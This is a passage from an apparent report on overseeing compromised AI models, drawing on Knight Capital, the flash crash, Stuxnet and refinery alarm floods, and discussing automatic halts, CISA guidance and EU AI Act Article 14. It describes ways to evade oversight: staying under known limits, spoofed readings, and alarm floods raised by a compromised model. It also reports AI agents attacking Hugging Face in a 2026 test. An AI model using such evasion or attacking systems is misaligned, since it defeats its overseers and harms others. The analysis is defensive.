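Military inquiries are often secret, but regulators and accident investigators usually publish their findings on civilian failures. Their reports can show, minute by minute, how an automated chain ran, which warnings people received and what stopped it. Most of these failures were accidents. The main exception is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked an Iranian nuclear plant and is the closest industrial parallel to a compromised model.

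### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

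The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones, sends them to exchanges and stops when it has bought or sold enough shares. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new software, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so orders with that switch set would still activate it on the missed server.

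When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated the old function. Without its counter, it kept sending new orders long after it had filled the original ones. Knight made 4 million unintended trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

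When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. At the average rate of trading, the position would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

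Technicians then searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average, so it would have done better to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

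The fault at Knight resembled a backdoor, although nobody had attacked the firm. It stayed dormant for years until an order with a particular setting reached a particular server. Anyone who tested the other seven servers would have found nothing wrong.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, thousands of US securities lost as much as 15% of their value in minutes and then rebounded. According to the official explanation, which Euromoney's *Securities trading* summarises, the sell-off began when a mutual fund used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts as a hedge against market losses. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

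The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for the first nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Each program was following its rules while reacting to the others' trades.

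Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors looking to take lasting positions sold a net 80,000 contracts, while others like them bought only 50,000, according to the official report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The price fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes of that period. The selling spread to shares because some traders buy futures and sell the matching shares whenever their prices diverge. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45, orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to about a quarter of their morning level.

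At 2:45:28 an automatic stop at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's owner, told the US Senate that the price rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in the three minutes after trading resumed. The mutual fund's program, which is thought to have started the fall, kept selling until 2:51, so the market recovered while it was still running.

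The owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. It had an interest in saying so, and a recovery after a pause doesn't prove the pause caused it. Five seconds is also too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so many of the returning orders probably came from other programs. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the stop had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

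The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling after it. The official report found that many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically when prices dropped, which removed buyers from a falling share market. A market-wide pause prevents anyone from selling until buyers return, but when one firm pauses, everyone else can keep selling.

Duffy testified that the exchange's review had found no sign of illegal activity. But Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. How much they contributed is disputed, so the flash crash may have been partly an accident and partly caused by someone manipulating the programs' inputs.

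### Machines halt, people diagnose and restart

Knight's failure and the flash crash suggest that machines should halt a process, and people should then work out what went wrong and decide when to restart it. A machine can enforce a simple limit in milliseconds, whatever caused the process to reach it. For example, Knight could have programmed its router to halt when it had traded 1% more shares than customers had ordered. That would have ended the failure almost immediately, whereas Knight's staff took 45 minutes.

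People are better suited to diagnosing the problem after a halt and deciding when to restart. A simple limit cannot distinguish a software fault from a sudden rush of genuine orders, and a machine that restarts by itself may repeat the failure. Halting first also makes the diagnosis safer. The technicians' mistaken fix would have done little harm if they had already disconnected the router. The exchange halted trading automatically but did not leave the restart to people, so trading resumed after five seconds whether or not anyone understood the fall.

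In the branching model, a higher catch rate slows a cascade and may let it die out, while a halt ends it at once but also blocks every sound decision. The halt should run separately from the AI model, and it must not cause damage itself, as the automatic sales did in the simulated market described earlier.

An attacker who knows a limit can stay under it. Suppose a firm halts trading whenever it loses $2 million in a day. An attacker who costs it $1.9 million a day never triggers the halt, and after 242 trading days has done as much damage as Knight's failure. But someone who reviews the monthly accounts would have plenty of time to notice the losses. Automatic stops are therefore most useful against fast damage, and human review against slow damage. An attacker could also trigger halts on purpose, to keep a firm from trading for a day or to teach its staff that halts are usually false alarms.

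### Normal readings at Natanz

In 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, malware that had been attacking the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the software and the plant and found that during the earlier of two kinds of attack, the control-room screens showed normal readings while the software put damaging stress on the centrifuges.

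The operators were on the loop and had the authority to shut the equipment down, but nothing on their screens indicated a problem. Because the attacker controlled the readings, more attentive operators would not have helped, and neither would an automatic alarm or a faster automatic stop that used the same readings.

The later kind of attack was cruder. Langner thinks experienced staff could have noticed it by ear if they had taken off their protective headsets in the centrifuge hall. The sound came directly from the machines, so the attacker could not replace it with a recording on a screen.

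The damage was also easy to mistake for ordinary breakdowns. The plant used an old, unreliable type of centrifuge that failed at a rate of up to 10% a year, according to officials cited by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Hershkovitz expects damage from poisoned maintenance forecasts to be disguised in the same way. The institute also found that a major problem directly affected at least 11 groups of linked centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that the plant's known troubles could have had another cause, so nobody outside Iran can say how much damage Stuxnet did.

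Stuxnet attacked conventional controllers, not an AI model, but it illustrates why a reviewer of any compromised system needs some information that the system does not control. That information could come from a separate sensor, a physical inspection or a call to someone who can see the equipment.

An accident at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 shows the same problem without an attacker. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that for almost six hours, a gauge showed the liquid in a tower falling back toward normal. The tower was flooding to a height of at least 120 feet, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*. The explosion that followed killed 15 people. The tower's second high-level alarm did not sound, which shows that a separate source of information also has to work when people need it.

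### Alarm floods

The operators at Natanz saw too little to act on, but operators can also miss a fault because they see too many warnings. Engineers call this an alarm flood, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

On 20 September 2022, a release of flammable liquid and a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reports that the control console recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours around the accident. During the last two hours, operators received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes. A single operator handling one alarm a minute would need almost 62 hours to deal with all 3,712.

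One of the alarms, marked high priority, warned that a drum in the refinery's fuel gas system was filling with liquid. But 55 alarms sounded between 6:10 and 6:17 that evening, and a board operator didn't radio colleagues about the drum until the end of that period, after a second, more urgent alarm. The fire started at 6:46. If the operators had recognised where the liquid was coming from and closed one valve, they could have prevented the accident or made it less severe.

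Operators can reduce a flood of alarms by temporarily silencing those they already know about, but this has risks. As another tower filled up, an operator silenced its two high-level alarms, so they no longer appeared among the active alarms on the screens.

Little in the refinery's monthly figures suggested that an alarm flood could become this severe. An industry standard recommends that a console be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours a month, which could all fall in one shift. The CSB asked the standard's publisher to add targets for individual floods. According to a later CSB summary, the refinery's new owner now checks its alarm floods daily as well as monthly.

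The CSB also concluded that shutting the unit down, or circulating the liquid inside it without processing more, would probably have given the crew a chance to cope. It recommended a clearer policy on workers' authority to stop unsafe work, with regular training on using it. But people in an alarm flood may be too busy to recognize that they are in one. An automatic stop could help, for example by switching the unit to circulation when alarms stay above a set rate for half an hour, provided that engineers had made sure the switch itself was safe.

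The Toledo alarms came from accidental faults, but an attacker could deliberately create a flood of alarms to hide an important one. A compromised model that monitors equipment could do this by reporting faults that don't exist. The reviewers' limited time would be the weak point, as with Waymo's backlog.

### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test involved about 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

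OpenAI therefore identified the likely source a week after the attack ended, too late for any review to stop it. No outsider is known to have altered the agents' behaviour, so they were not compromised models in this report's sense. The incident still shows how much many agents can do before the people responsible for them find out.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a software maintainer rejected malicious code from an AI agent. This is encouraging because the maintainer had authority over the project, but one case does not show how often maintainers would catch malicious code. Maintainers also have less time to review each change when agents submit more of them, as happened to the developers who reviewed a shrinking share of their company's code.

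### What it costs to stop

The harm from an automatic stop depends on what happens to the process when it stops. A refinery can often slow down, circulate its materials or shut down in stages. This loses production, and restarting carries risks. At Toledo, equipment was restarting in two of the months with the most alarms. But a refinery can usually reach a safe state and stay there while people investigate.

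A power grid can't be paused in the same way, because supply must match demand from moment to moment. If a power station disconnects unexpectedly, others have to make up the difference, and when a line switches off to prevent damage, its load shifts to neighbouring lines. Operators may be able to disconnect a suspect AI system safely, but they can't shut down the grid along with it without causing a blackout. They need a simpler control method that can take over immediately, such as fixed settings or manual dispatch, and they have to keep it working even if they rarely use it.

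An aircraft can't stop in mid-air either. When its automation fails, control passes to the pilots, who may not be ready. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic because ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots lost control and all 228 people on board died. The sensors failed by accident, and disconnecting was a reasonable response to unreliable readings, but handing a problem to people doesn't guarantee that they will solve it.

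A trading firm can stop within seconds, and the main cost is lost business, though it may also be left with positions it can't sell. Suppose an unnecessary halt would have cost Knight $500,000. If losses built up evenly, a halt after the first minute would have saved about $450 million, enough to pay for 900 unnecessary halts. Knight could therefore have set a very cautious limit and still saved money, even if it expected a failure on that scale only once in several years.

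Stopping one part is often less disruptive than stopping everything. Knight could have disconnected the router and kept its other systems running, and a grid operator can ignore an AI forecast without switching off a power station. Designers make this possible by giving each AI system its own off switch and keeping a working alternative ready. If they don't, staff have to choose between running a suspect model and shutting everything down, and may wait too long because both choices look bad.

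### Rules on oversight and stopping

The US market access rule, which Knight broke, is unusual in requiring limits that work without a person. Since 2011, it has required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. A few months before the failure, its chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed this, but it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC treated as a violation in itself. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). A legal requirement for an automatic stop gives little protection unless someone tests the stop.

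Guidance for infrastructure operators gives people a larger role. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a human is in the loop, and warns that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

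Several recommendations in the CISA guidance address the weaknesses in the cases above. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. Listening to the equipment might have provided such a check at Natanz. Each AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and staff should keep up the skills to run it that way. Where an AI system changes how equipment operates, the guidance suggests safety thresholds or separate sensors that trigger human intervention. But the recommendations are voluntary, and CISA gives no figures for how often reviewers catch a bad output.

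Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include safety components of electricity, gas and water networks. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

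Article 14 requires developers to provide the system in a way that helps its overseers stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires protection against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading.

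These duties were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green compared what 41 policies expected of reviewers with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He argues that the policies can then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who approved its output. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence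 that the proposed oversight works. The agency's decision would then go to public review.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it also requires developers to build an interface that makes effective oversight possible, and that another article requires organisations to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Design and training can make a difference. The trainees who saw a few wrong diagnoses in advance checked a machine's advice more thoroughly, and the people who could test their suspicions about a classifier judged it far better than those who could not.

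The reply is weaker on automation bias, because awareness alone may not help much. The radiologists told about tampered scans still missed nine in ten of the removed tumours. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to measure how much reviewers catch, so a company could provide training, a clear interface and a stop button without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything. Green's demand for evidence would fill that gap, and a company could meet it by inserting known errors, as airports do. If reviewers catch too few, the company could give them independent information, set automatic limits or take the decision away from the model.
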